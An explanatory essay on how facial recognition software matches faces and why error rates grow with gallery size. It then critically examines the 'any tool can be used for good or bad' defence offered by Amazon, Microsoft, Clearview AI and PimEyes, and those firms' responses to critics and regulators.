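# Facial recognition harms and the defence that any technology can be used for good or bad

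## How facial recognition works and what the dispute is about

Facial recognition software estimates how alike two faces are, so that a person or a machine can decide whether they belong to the same individual. Phones use it to recognise their owners, airports to check passengers against their passports, and police forces to identify people on CCTV. Researchers had a working version in the 1960s. According to Selwyn, Andrejevic and colleagues in *Facial Recognition Technology*, it became practical on a large scale only in the 2010s, with deep learning, cheap cameras and the mass of labelled photographs on social media.

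Critics object that the software misidentifies people and lets its operators track people who are under no suspicion. They argue that both harms fall hardest on marginalised groups, and the cases Selwyn and colleagues list include wrongful arrests of members of minorities in the United States and the Chinese authorities' suppression of the Uyghurs. Some critics want a complete ban. Developers have often replied with the dual-use defence, which holds that people can use a face-matching tool, like any other tool, for good or bad, so the bad uses are no reason to blame its maker or ban it. They place responsibility on users or lawmakers instead. The technology does have good uses. Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of face images from the web, points to the use of its app to identify victims of child sexual abuse. Bowser, King and colleagues interviewed 16 experts at nine institutions,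 most of them private companies, for *Broadening the Conversation around Facial Recognition* (2021). Every company described the software as an aid to human judgement, "a tool, an indicator".

Whether that answer works depends partly on who controls what inside the system, so it is worth going through the machinery in some detail.

### From a photograph to a score

Much of the public evidence on how well these systems perform comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory that tests algorithms submitted by their developers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, describe the usual sequence of steps:

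1. A camera captures an image, and a detector finds the face in it.
2. A feature extractor, typically a neural network, turns the face into a list of numbers, which engineers call a feature vector or template.
3. A comparator takes two such lists and produces a similarity score, a single number expressing how alike the two faces look to the software.
4. The system checks the score against a threshold. At or above it, the system reports a match.

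The developer trains the extractor in advance on photographs labelled with people's identities. In operation, the extractor mostly handles people who were not in those photographs. The numbers in a template represent patterns the developer kept because they were useful for finding similarities, not measurements such as the distance between the eyes. SWGDE's *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, a statement by a working group of forensic practitioners, explains that the eyes, nose and mouth affect these patterns but do not correspond to them one-to-one.

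The police force, shop or other body that uses the software usually controls the camera, and errors at this early stage carry through to later steps. Grother and colleagues give the example of a lens with too narrow a field of view, which cuts off the top of a tall person's head and can cause a rejection at almost any later stage. They also note that a badly configured camera can produce unrecognisable pictures without any fault in the algorithm.

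It is less clear who controls the threshold. Grother's lecture slides, *Face Recognition* (2026), describe it as a value the system owner sets to carry out a policy. The 2019 report adds that the value comes from an earlier calibration and that the vendor usually specifies it. So the deployer formally chooses the threshold that turns a score into a decision, but often relies on the developer's advice.

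The score has no natural unit. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through four algorithms. A 2024 algorithm from the French company Idemia gave 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but failed to match the two pictures. Another 2014 algorithm gave 2521, but nearly half of all comparisons between different people would score at least that high.

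This is the first reason why a "93 percent match" is not a 93 percent chance of having the right person. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that a search on a system running Idemia algorithms gave Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested in 2024, a 93 percent similarity score. Given the size of Idemia's score in the Lennon example, the percentage was presumably rescaled from some other number, and rescaling a similarity score does not turn it into a probability.

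The second reason would hold even for a perfectly calibrated score. The chance that this man is the culprit depends on how rarely two strangers look this alike, but also on how many strangers' pictures the software searched and whether the culprit's picture was also in the collection. If it was not, the match is wrong, whatever the score. Large collections make the problem worse because they contain more similar people, which tends to raise the scores (NIST, 2019).

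### Verification, identification and gender classification

Verification compares one face with one stored face to check a claimed identity. A phone using verification can determine only whether a face is its owner's, not who else it might belong to. Identification compares one face (the probe) with many stored faces (the gallery) to find out who someone is. Almost all of the dispute about surveillance concerns identification.

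Gender classification software guesses from a single image whether a face is a man's or a woman's. It does not establish who the person is. Two widely cited MIT studies that found poor accuracy on Black women tested gender classifiers. Grother and colleagues complain that people have used those studies to indict facial recognition, which the studies did not evaluate. A classifier has built-in categories, whereas a recognition algorithm has no built-in notion of any particular person and works only by comparing two faces, so the age, sex and race of both people affect the result. We therefore cannot use a high error rate in guessing the sex of Black women to infer how often recognition software confuses one Black woman with another. Grother and colleagues still treat the MIT work as a warning that a person's demographic group can have a sizeable effect on software that processes faces, and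 that quality varies considerably between developers.

Unlocking a phone is the most familiar use of verification. The other uses that matter for this dispute are forms of identification:

- **Retrospective facial recognition.** Police search a stored image, such as a CCTV still, after an event. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reports 252,798 such searches in 2024; the UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records.
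- **Live facial recognition.** Cameras scan passers-by in real time against a gallery of wanted people, called a watchlist, and officers nearby decide what to do about a match. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in this way in 2024.
- **Shop watchlists.** Retailers connect the software to their CCTV to pick out known shoplifters or troublemakers at the door.
- **Face search engines.** Services such as PimEyes take a photo of a face and return matching pictures from the web.
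- **Smart glasses.** A camera in the frame can supply the probe, which may then be anyone the wearer happens to look at.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Every system makes two kinds of mistake. It can link two different people, which is a false positive, or fail to link two pictures of the same person, which is a miss. Engineers count these separately for verification and identification, and each rate has its own denominator:

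- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that score below it.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return at least one match.
- The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them.

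An officer acting on an alert would most like to know what share of reported matches are wrong, which none of these figures measures. POST gives both sorts of figure for the Metropolitan Police's live deployments in 2024–25. Ten of 2,077 alerts were false, or about one in 200. The same ten errors also appear as a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent, apparently calculated from all the faces the cameras scanned, about three million.

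Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more true matches to be missed, and lowering it does the reverse. Two photos of different people usually get a low score and two photos of the same person usually get a high one, but the ranges overlap because some strangers look very alike and some photos are old or blurred. Only a better algorithm or better photos can shrink the overlap.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, measured the trade-off between false matches and missed ones using a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. With no threshold, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches. When the testers set the threshold so that one in a thousand searches for people not in the gallery returned a match, the two best algorithms missed between 3 and 5 percent of the people who were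 in it, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8 percent. Those results are five years old and algorithms have improved since, but the trade-off remains.

Which error is worse depends on the use. One of the companies that Bowser and colleagues interviewed called a false positive in access control "a disaster" and a false negative an "inconvenience", since a legitimate user can try again. When a system looks for deportees at a border, a false negative is the security failure, while a false positive affects an innocent traveller. Operators can also change the threshold partway through a search. In Grother's example of Clearview AI's product, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, but the operator can lower it to 42, and the same software then returns two leads for the same photograph.

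Demographic differentials are differences in error rates between groups defined by race, sex or age. They arise because most systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. If strangers within one group tend to score higher against each other than strangers within another, the same threshold produces more false matches in the first group. Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100.

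### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for face unlocking on its phones (higher for twins, siblings and young children). This is excellent for a phone, since few strangers will ever try to unlock it. In a search, the same rate can produce many more false matches, because the system compares one face with many others.

Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, gives the derivation. Let f be the false match rate and N the number of people in the gallery, and suppose that the person in the probe is not among them. The chance that one comparison avoids a false match is 1 − f. The chance that all N comparisons avoid one is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match, which is the FPIR, is therefore

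FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million and N is one million, this comes to about 63 percent. For a group whose false match rate is ten times higher, it is 99.995 percent. The table also gives results for smaller galleries.

| People in the gallery | FPIR if f is 1 in 1,000,000 | FPIR if f is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
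| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

At watchlist size, the group with the higher rate has nearly ten times the risk per search. In the largest gallery, the percentages are closer together because both are approaching 100, but each search still returns an average of ten wrong names for that group and one for the other. False alerts also increase with the number of searches. A camera that scans 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000 people, none of whom walk past, would produce about 100 false alerts at the lower rate and about 950 at the higher.

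The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that f is the same for each of them, but neither is quite true. All the comparisons in a search share one probe, and a blurred probe may resemble many people at once, so false matches tend to cluster in certain searches, which return several wrong names. For a given average f, this makes the true FPIR lower than the formula predicts. The make-up of the gallery also matters, so NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends the formula with a separate false match rate for each pairing of groups. If the higher rate applies only between members of the same group, and they make up a fifth of the million people in the gallery, the FPIR for that group is about 94 percent. NIST also cautions that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as a series of one-to-one comparisons. Some of these adjust their scores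 so that the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, which also reduces the differences between groups.

Searching a large gallery can still work despite the 63 percent figure, but the threshold has to be far stricter than a phone's. In the 2021 tests, Grother and colleagues calculated that holding false positives to one in 400 searches of 12 million faces required a false match rate of about one in five billion. The two best algorithms could reach that rate without a steep rise in misses.

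Many police searches do not use a threshold in this way. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that a search generally has two settings, one for how many top candidates to return and one for how similar a face must be to make the list. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the threshold is zero and the system always returns a fixed number of faces, say 50, for a human to review. The FPIR is then 100 percent by design, because even a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns 50 candidates. SWGDE therefore insists that candidates are investigative leads and that police must investigate further before making an arrest.

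Grother and colleagues argue that in this mode demographic differentials in the algorithm's false positives are "immaterial", since every search returns a list of the same length and the reviewer's response is what matters. They are right about the rate, but they seem to us to understate the software's part, because the algorithm still determines which 50 faces the reviewer sees. When the culprit is not in the gallery, these are the 50 strangers the software scores as most like him, and they are likely to resemble him more closely in a larger gallery.

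## What developers said in their defence

The best-known statements of the dual-use defence date from 2018 to 2022 and come from executives or backers of Amazon, Microsoft, Clearview AI and PimEyes. Most were responding to a particular demand, such as to stop selling to the police or to explain what stops users from stalking people. They compared their products with a computer, a broom, a steel mill, a car and a gun, but drew different conclusions. Amazon wanted critics to drop the idea of a ban, while Microsoft's president wanted Congress to regulate the whole industry.

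### Amazon and the civil rights groups

In 2016 Amazon announced Rekognition, a cloud service that analyses images and video. Its customers included police forces. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained emails between Amazon staff and law enforcement agencies in Oregon and Florida. Officers in Oregon had an app that compared faces with a database of 300,000 mugshots. On 22 May the ACLU and 33 other groups wrote to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, asking him to "take Rekognition off the table for governments" (ACLU of Northern California, 2018).

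Amazon first responded with a short press statement. The BBC's *Amazon defends providing police facial recognition tech* quotes the company as saying that "our quality of life would be much worse today" if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it. Amazon asked critics to imagine that customers could not buy a computer because they might use it for something illegal. It also said that customers must "comply with the law and be responsible", as quoted in Fortune's *Critics ask Amazon to stop selling facial recognition technology to police* (2018). Its examples of good uses included finding lost children and identifying guests at that month's royal wedding.

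Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU in California, told the BBC that it is "difficult and often impossible to undo the harms" once communities have powerful surveillance technology. He objected that Amazon was entering the market before it or the local police forces buying the product had set any meaningful limits on its use. The ACLU also reported, in *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*, that Amazon's promotional material had recommended Rekognition to police for identifying people in body camera footage. Amazon deleted the recommendation after the ACLU complained, but its policies still allowed the practice. This weakens the comparison with a computer, because Amazon itself had suggested the disputed use to its customers.

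Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gave a fuller answer on 1 June in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*. He repeated the computer comparison and called a ban "the wrong approach". He wrote that customers were already using Rekognition to prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families, that there had been "no reported law enforcement abuse", and that AWS was "not the only provider of services like these". He also wrote that each organisation that adopts a technology "must act responsibly or risk legal penalties and public condemnation".

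Wood still gave Amazon a role in preventing misuse. Amazon's acceptable use policy forbids customers to break the law, violate anyone's constitutional rights or do anything that may harm others, and the company cuts off those who do. Wood did not explain how Amazon would learn that a police force had breached this broad policy.

Bezos acknowledged that people might put Amazon's products to "bad uses" and expected society's eventual "immune response" to deal with them. A larger coalition replied in a January 2019 letter that waiting for such a response was "wholly irresponsible", as quoted in the ACLU's *Pressure Mounts on Amazon, Microsoft, and Google Against Selling Facial Recognition*. Amazon did shift slightly. The technology news site Packt Hub reported that Michael Punke, the AWS vice-president for public policy, supported regulation and had proposed guidelines against misuse.

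Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, went furthest in disclaiming responsibility. *Amazon's next big thing may redefine big*, a BBC article from June 2019, reported that he did not think it was Amazon's job to make sure customers used Rekognition accurately or ethically. "That's not my decision to make," Vogels said. He compared AI to steel, which sometimes goes into incubators for babies and sometimes into guns, and said that society must decide through debate and policy-making where a technology may be used. San Francisco's supervisors had just done so by banning the software as intrusive and biased. Under Vogels's argument, Amazon has no grounds to object to that ban, whereas Wood had opposed bans in principle.

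*Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (Boghani, 2020) reported an interview that Andy Jassy, then chief executive of AWS, gave to the documentary series FRONTLINE in September 2019. Jassy said that with any technology, "the people that use the technology have to be responsible for it", and must answer for irresponsible use. He said he would sell to foreign governments unless US law forbade it. If Amazon had documented cases of a customer breaking the law or impinging on civil liberties, it would bar that customer from all of AWS. But he said there had never been "any reported misuse" by law enforcement in two and a half years, and added, "Let's see if somehow they abuse the technology." He also repeated an earlier call for federal rules.

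Whether the absence of reports means much depends on who is able to report. Jassy said that complaining was easy. Boghani pointed out that people cannot complain about a search they do not know about, and gave the example of a man facing drug charges in Florida in 2016 who learned that facial recognition had made him a suspect only when he questioned the detectives under oath. The arrest report had not mentioned it. Cagle made the same objection, telling FRONTLINE that Amazon was leaving "regular people, you and me" to find out whether the police were secretly monitoring them, and was "waiting until people are really harmed" before making decisions.

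Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist for AI at Amazon, had signed a letter asking the company to stop selling the software to police. She doubted that facial recognition was "battle-tested" for the dark and grainy images police often have. She thought Amazon shared responsibility for ensuring that customers used its software in the context it was designed for. She also argued against waiting for lawmakers, because they usually understand a new technology less well than the companies developing it, so regulation lags and the companies have to act first.

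### Microsoft's broom

Microsoft's statement arose from a dispute over its contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In an old marketing post about the contract, the company had mentioned that ICE might use facial recognition. A tweet drew attention to the post in June 2018, during the controversy over the separation of migrant children from their families at the US border. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the contract covered email, calendars and document management, not facial recognition, but some critics still wanted the company to cancel it.

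Smith responded on 13 July with a long post on the company's blog, *Facial recognition technology: The need for public regulation and corporate responsibility*. He began, "All tools can be used for good or ill," and gave the example of a broom, which can sweep the floor or hit someone over the head. He added that a more powerful tool can do more good and more damage, and he used the comparison to argue for a law.

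Smith argued for legislation partly because it seemed more sensible to him "to ask an elected government to regulate companies" than to have unelected companies regulate the government. He also argued that even if one or several companies changed their practices, "problems will remain if others do not", because governments could buy from another supplier. Amazon's Wood had mentioned other suppliers while defending continued sales. Smith cited them as the reason for rules that would bind every seller, though the same reasoning also gave Microsoft an excuse not to withdraw on its own.

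He asked Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission and listed questions for it, among them:

- whether the law should limit the use of unaided facial recognition as evidence of guilt;
- whether systems should have to reach a minimum accuracy;
- whether shops should have to post notices, and companies obtain consent before collecting images;
- what rights people should have if a system misidentifies them.

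Smith said government action did not "absolve technology companies of our own ethical responsibilities". He committed Microsoft to reducing bias, publishing principles and deploying the technology more slowly, and said the company had already turned down some customers because of the risk to human rights. He also conceded that correcting the bias would not be enough, since a government could use a fair and accurate system to record who attends a political rally.

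Reactions varied. BetaNews' *Microsoft calls for government regulation of facial recognition* called the broom comparison "a terrible analogy". BNN Bloomberg (2018) noted that Microsoft's tone was "somewhat different" from Amazon's. Michael Posner, in NYU Stern's *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology*, praised Smith and agreed that governments and companies should both take more responsibility. Neema Singh Guliani, the ACLU's legislative counsel, also welcomed the call for debate, but in a statement on the ACLU of Northern California's site she asked Congress for a moratorium and the companies to stop selling to governments.

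The sharpest criticism concerned what Microsoft would do before a law was passed. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), a coalition of rights groups told the company that it had a responsibility "to do more than speak about ethical principles". They argued that there could be no meaningful debate if the product was already spreading through government agencies. They contrasted Microsoft with Google, which had announced in December 2018 that it would not sell a facial recognition surveillance product until someone had addressed the dangers. Smith's post has no good answer to this criticism, because he wanted the public to decide, but every sale before a law was passed made the technology harder to restrict later.

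### Clearview AI and the claim that nobody can ban it

Clearview AI became widely known in January 2020 through an article by Kashmir Hill in the New York Times. David Scalzo, one of Clearview's investors, gave her a much bleaker version of the defence. He told her that because information constantly increases, "there's never going to be privacy". "Laws have to determine what's legal, but you can't ban technology," he said. He admitted that this might lead to "a dystopian future or something", but maintained that a ban would still be impossible. Reason (2024), reviewing Hill's later book about the company, notes that he also pointed out how much the police loved the app.

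Scalzo's argument works even if the tool does a great deal of harm, provided that nobody can stop it. Read (2020) answered him in New York magazine, in *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Impossible*. Read was most unsettled by the pervasive sense that nothing could be done about Clearview, and he took Scalzo's remark as a candid expression of a founding principle of Silicon Valley.

The product's history gives some support to both men. According to the Free Speech Project's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI defends use of its controversial technology*, Eric Schmidt, then a Google executive, said in 2011 that Google would not pursue mass facial recognition because the possibilities for misuse were "very concerning". A company able to build such a tool could therefore choose not to, but its choice did not bind anyone else, and a start-up eventually built one.

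Hari Sreenivasan interviewed Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's founder and chief executive, for PBS's *Clearview AI CEO Defends Facial Recognition Software* (2020). By February 2020, more than 600 police departments in the United States and Canada were using the app to search over three billion photographs. When Sreenivasan said that "the technology is what the technology is", whatever the company intended, Ton-That replied that technology is "always run by people", and that the people at Clearview had strong beliefs about how customers should use it. He said someone else might build something similar and misuse it, "but that's not what we're going to do".

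Sreenivasan brought up cars and guns, saying they kill many people despite all the laws about them. Ton-That accepted the comparison, but said that people can drive cars into buildings and rarely do. He favoured federal guidelines on the use of facial recognition, and thought the choice was now between "bad facial recognition and responsible facial recognition".

Ton-That's answer relies far more on trust in Clearview than Vogels's does on trust in Amazon, so Sreenivasan tested it. Ton-That said supervisors in each department could see their officers' search histories. Asked who polices the police, he said that departments had procedures and that the police were "some of the most monitored people in all of society". He ruled out sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. When Sreenivasan asked about countries that treat being gay as a crime, he said only that Clearview wanted to do everything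 correctly and was focusing on the United States and Canada. He also declined at first to name his investors, to protect their privacy, and laughed when Sreenivasan remarked on the irony.

Ton-That also said that the software had caused no wrongful arrests, that worries about misuse were so far "hypothetical", and that independent testing had found no false positives for any race. The last claim can describe only a particular test, because the trade-off between false matches and misses implies that no search system can rule out false positives in general. Clearview had also advertised its part in solving a case that the New York police called the "rice cooker incident", but a police spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the department had identified the suspect with its own system and arrest photographs. Ton-That replied that the department had been trying Clearview out for some months.

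He gave much the same defence in April 2022, in a live Washington Post interview that Biometric Update summarised in *Clearview CEO argues for facial recognition regulation and education in live interview*. This time he brought up cars himself, as a dangerous new technology that was sold before it was regulated. He said Clearview was not responsible for policing each search, but it required officers to enter a case number and a type of crime, and would withdraw access from any client that abused the service. He again said that nobody had reported a misidentification or a wrongful arrest.

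### PimEyes and the gun maker

Unlike the other three companies, PimEyes lets anyone use its product. Giorgi Gobronidze, a security scholar from Georgia, bought the company in December 2021. In 2022, the German news site netzpolitik.org asked him whether PimEyes was a tool for stalkers, and used part of his answer as a headline, *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*. He said that if someone kills with a gun, the person who used it is guilty, not the person who made it. But he added, "Yes, we have to ensure that the risks are minimized, this is our responsibility."

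He described what PimEyes did about the risks. Customers had to pay, which tied each account to billing details that the company would give to the police. Its searches excluded the dark web and social media. It blocked access from Iran, Syria and, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia. Staff looked for suspicious patterns, such as a man uploading pictures of ten different women in a day, and had recently banned 25 subscribers to the most expensive plan.

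The interviewer asked how PimEyes would know whether a customer searching for three friends had their permission. "We don't know this and we don't check it," Gobronidze said. He said that verifying identities would mean collecting far more information about people and turn the company into a "data accumulating monster". The interviewer concluded that PimEyes would not notice a stalker who was not too obvious. Gobronidze replied that it might notice someone stalking children, and that looking up a neighbour was not a problem.

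Gobronidze conceded that "maybe theoretically" PimEyes was stronger as a weapon than as a protection. In practice, he said, most users were women, and the company had already had more than 10,000 images removed from other websites, 90 percent of them revenge pornography. He said no crimes had been committed through PimEyes, apparently because the police had not asked for any customer's data. This claim has the same weakness as Jassy's figure, since a woman who does not know how a stalker found her cannot mention PimEyes to the police. Gobronidze had also just described banning customers for suspicious behaviour. Finally, he argued, much as Scalzo had, that PimEyes could disappear from the market, "but there will still be copies out there".

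Other journalists found people using PimEyes in ways Gobronidze said they should not. One user told the Star Tribune's *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* that he searched for explicit photographs of his Facebook friends. The blog Pixel Envy's *A Profile of PimEyes, Which Performs Facial Recognition on Public Photos* ridiculed Gobronidze's reliance on people to act "ethically", and observed that PimEyes checked people more strictly when they asked to be removed from its results than when they searched for someone. The Intercept, an investigative news site, asked him about safeguards for children. According to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facial recognition tool PimEyes allegedly could contribute to child exploitation*, his answers varied, and he said he had given the task to his technical staff, who "have to bring me a solution".

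### Six claims in one defence

The statements run together at least six claims, which are worth separating because they need different kinds of support.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The tool is neutral | Amazon in 2018 (computer), Smith (broom), Vogels (steel), Gobronidze (gun) |
| It already does good | Amazon in 2018, Vogels, Jassy, Ton-That, Gobronidze |
| The user is responsible | Amazon in 2018, Jassy, Gobronidze |
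| Society or lawmakers must decide | Smith, Punke, Vogels, Jassy, Ton-That; Scalzo in half a sentence |
| Nobody has reported any misuse | Wood, Jassy, Ton-That, Gobronidze |
| Someone else would build or sell it anyway | Gobronidze; Smith, as a reason for a law; Scalzo, who said that no ban could work |

The neutrality claim is a form of what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, the view that tools carry no values and only their uses are good or bad. Audits and arrest records can't settle whether the thesis is true, and even if it is, the maker might still be to blame. The claims about what good the technology has done and what misuse has been reported are factual, so they can be true one year and false the next. The companies have so far been the main source for both.

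The claim that users are responsible is easy to confuse with the claim that lawmakers must decide, because both move the decision away from the company. Existing law may be enough if users are responsible, but probably not if lawmakers must decide, and somebody still has to choose what to sell until they act. Smith recognised this and accepted interim duties for Microsoft. Vogels did not say who should decide in the meantime.

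Scalzo's claim that nobody can ban the technology is hard to reconcile with most of the other defences. It gives no reason to think the product is good or its maker careful, and if true, it would also be an argument against the laws that Smith and Ton-That wanted.

### Senator Blackburn and PimEyes

PimEyes had to defend itself again in 2025, this time to a US senator. Politico reported in August that activists led by Dominick Skinner, who runs a project called the ICE List, had used the site to help identify at least 20 immigration officers. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Gobronidze on 17 September. The terms of service allowed customers to search only for themselves, and Blackburn (2025) called this an "ethical honor system" that took no account of doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to expose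 them), stalking or harm to children. She accepted that the technology could help to find dangerous offenders "in the carefully trained hands of law enforcement", but she objected to giving it to everyone.

She asked seven questions, several of them about this rule. She asked what the "necessary measures" were that PimEyes said it took to enforce it. People had to upload an identity document to remove themselves from the results, so she asked what the company did to make sure that searchers were looking for their own faces. Subscribers could also receive an alert when a new picture appeared, and she asked what would stop a stalker from receiving alerts about a victim.

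Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator's claims of enabling ICE doxing* describes the eight-page reply Gobronidze sent on 23 September. He wrote that PimEyes was "not biometric facial recognition" but a search engine that compares images and returns links to public web pages. He said it gave out no names or addresses and kept no database of faceprints "tied to identities", and that the main danger to officers came from personal details already widely published online. He listed filters to protect children, limits on the number of searches and tools for detecting abuse, and offered to demonstrate them to the senator's staff.

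Gobronidze told netzpolitik.org in 2022 that PimEyes had hashed about 2.1 billion unique faces at most, meaning it had converted them into numerical codes for searching. Even if a collection of face codes contains no names, the web pages it links to often do, so the faces can still be "tied to identities".

Blackburn's second letter, dated 31 October, rejected nearly all of this. She called the distinction between biometric and photographic comparison "semantic rather than substantive", because people use the site to identify others whichever method it uses. Gobronidze had written that authorities found no violation of data protection law, but Blackburn called compliance "an insufficient defense" when the law offered too little protection. He had also written that users agree to search only for themselves. She replied that this "shifts responsibility and accountability from the software itself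 to the users' self-protection", and that an agreement in small print means little without clear enforcement.

She granted that PimEyes does not create the pictures and that they are already public, but she said it contributes by "discovering, recovering, concentrating, and linking information once scattered". This objection is more precise than calling the tool dangerous because it identifies what the software does before any user decides how to use the results. She also asked how many accounts PimEyes had closed for targeting officers, what share of misuse it had detected itself, how it verified the self-search rule, and whether it could screen for uniforms and badges.

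Gobronidze wrote on 3 November that "PimEyes has nothing to defend against: the facts speak for themselves." He said the company had blocked 6,998 accounts and intercepted 7,414 searches between 1 January and 1 November. It had itself detected the cases behind 99.92 percent of its 14,424 enforcement actions. He could not say how many involved officers, because PimEyes does not record the occupation of the person searched for. He said automatically suppressing searches for officers would be "noisy" and might censor journalism, but the company would temporarily remove links if law enforcement made a verified request.

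These figures show that PimEyes enforces its rules and that people often break them, but not how much of the misuse it catches. Outside reports account for only about a dozen of the actions, which could mean that the company's own detection is excellent or that victims seldom know whom to complain to. In September, Biometric Update's *Republican senator targets overseas facial recognition site over ICE doxing* put the number of accounts blocked since June at "more than 150", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Either most of the blocks fell outside those months or the company was counting differently. On the self-search rule, Gobronidze told Biometric Update that PimEyes acts on signals such as automated searching and attempts to get round the rule, but he did not describe any check that the face in a photograph belongs to the customer.

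Senator Marsha Blackburn published the exchange on 4 November. Her office wrote in a press release, *Blackburn Presses Facial Recognition Company for Evading Responsibility* (2025), that PimEyes had failed to "take responsibility" for activists' use of its technology. Biometric Update looked for an independently verified case of someone using PimEyes to identify a federal officer as she alleged, and found none. Gobronidze denied that the site could unmask covered faces, and said that anyone with a photograph could still find a name without PimEyes by using data brokers, social media and public archives.

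Her own bill, the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act, is slightly inconsistent with her letters. It would criminalize publishing a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. It would therefore punish the person who publishes the name, much as Gobronidze recommended with the gun comparison. She asks only in the October letter that legislation also cover platforms like PimEyes.

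In 2022 Gobronidze counted limits on the search engine's capacity among his precautions, but in July 2025 he announced a tool to search for faces in billions of online videos. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces* described it as even more powerful than the existing tool.

### Developers who turned customers away

Some developers did not accept that the decision belonged to their customers. Brian Brackeen, chief executive of the facial recognition company Kairos, explained in Marketplace's *The problem of governments using facial recognition software* (2018) why the company's code of ethics prohibited sales to governments. The interview appeared on 24 May, two days after the coalition's letter to Amazon. A month later, he wrote an opinion piece calling police use of commercial facial recognition "irresponsible and dangerous".

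Brackeen, who is Black, argued that existing software had been trained on too few images of people of colour for police to rely on it, and that a misidentification could lead to a wrongful conviction "or far worse". That argument alone would support waiting until the software improved, but he also wrote, as Gizmodo Australia reported, that any company willingly handing the software to a government, American or foreign, was "wilfully endangering people's lives". He called on the head of every company in the industry to stop such sales. He told Axios that Kairos had turned down several police departments, the body camera maker Axon and the CIA's venture capital arm (*CEO of facial-recognition company calls police use "irresponsible"*, 2018).

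Axios objected that the police would now buy from someone else, perhaps a company that cared less about bias. This is the argument about other suppliers again, now used against a refusal to sell. It has some force against a company acting alone, which may be why Brackeen wanted the whole industry to stop. Axios also noted that Kairos was raising money at the time and stood to gain from the publicity. Brackeen said the timing was unrelated.

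Microsoft refused a police customer too. Smith told an audience at Stanford in April 2019 that a California law enforcement agency had wanted the software in its officers' cars and body cameras. "Anytime they pulled anyone over, they wanted to run a face scan," he said, according to Claims Journal (2019). Microsoft concluded that the software would lead officers to hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often than others, because it had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. "We said this technology is not your answer," Smith said. The company had also turned down a deal with a country considered not free, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts* reported, but had agreed to supply a US prison.

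Smith's refusal is hard to reconcile with Vogels's claim, two months later, that such decisions are not for the developer to make. Microsoft knew about an error pattern in its own product, looked at how one customer planned to use it, and predicted who would suffer, without needing to wait for a report of misuse. In June 2020 it stopped selling facial recognition to all US police departments until Congress passed a national law. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) describes the similar moves IBM and Amazon had already made.

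## Does it follow that the maker is not to blame?

Microsoft's president and Amazon's technology chief both began from the observation that people can put a tool to good or bad ends. Brad Smith went on to ask for a law and turned away a police customer, while Werner Vogels said that such decisions were not Amazon's to make. The observation evidently settles very little by itself. Written out in full, the dual-use defence needs several more steps:

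1. People can use facial recognition for good or bad.
2. If people can use a tool for good or bad, the tool itself is morally neutral.
3. If a tool is morally neutral, only its users are to blame for the harm they do with it.
4. Therefore the makers of facial recognition are not to blame for that harm.
5. If only the users are to blame, lawmakers should punish bad users and leave the tool alone.
6. Therefore lawmakers should not restrict facial recognition.

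Premise 1 is trivially true. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who points out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas, and that torturers have played pop music on repeat. Since the premise is true of both missile guidance and pop songs, we can't use it to decide how to treat either.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false as stated. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend shares the blame for the crash, whether or not cars have values. Premise 5 is false too, because governments often restrict things without blaming whoever made them. Kranzberg (1986) recounts in *Technology and History* how Western countries banned the insecticide DDT after discovering that it threatened the food chain of birds, fish and eventually people. The case for that ban did not depend on any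 wrongdoing by the manufacturers. Smith could therefore accept premise 1 and want legislation without contradicting himself.

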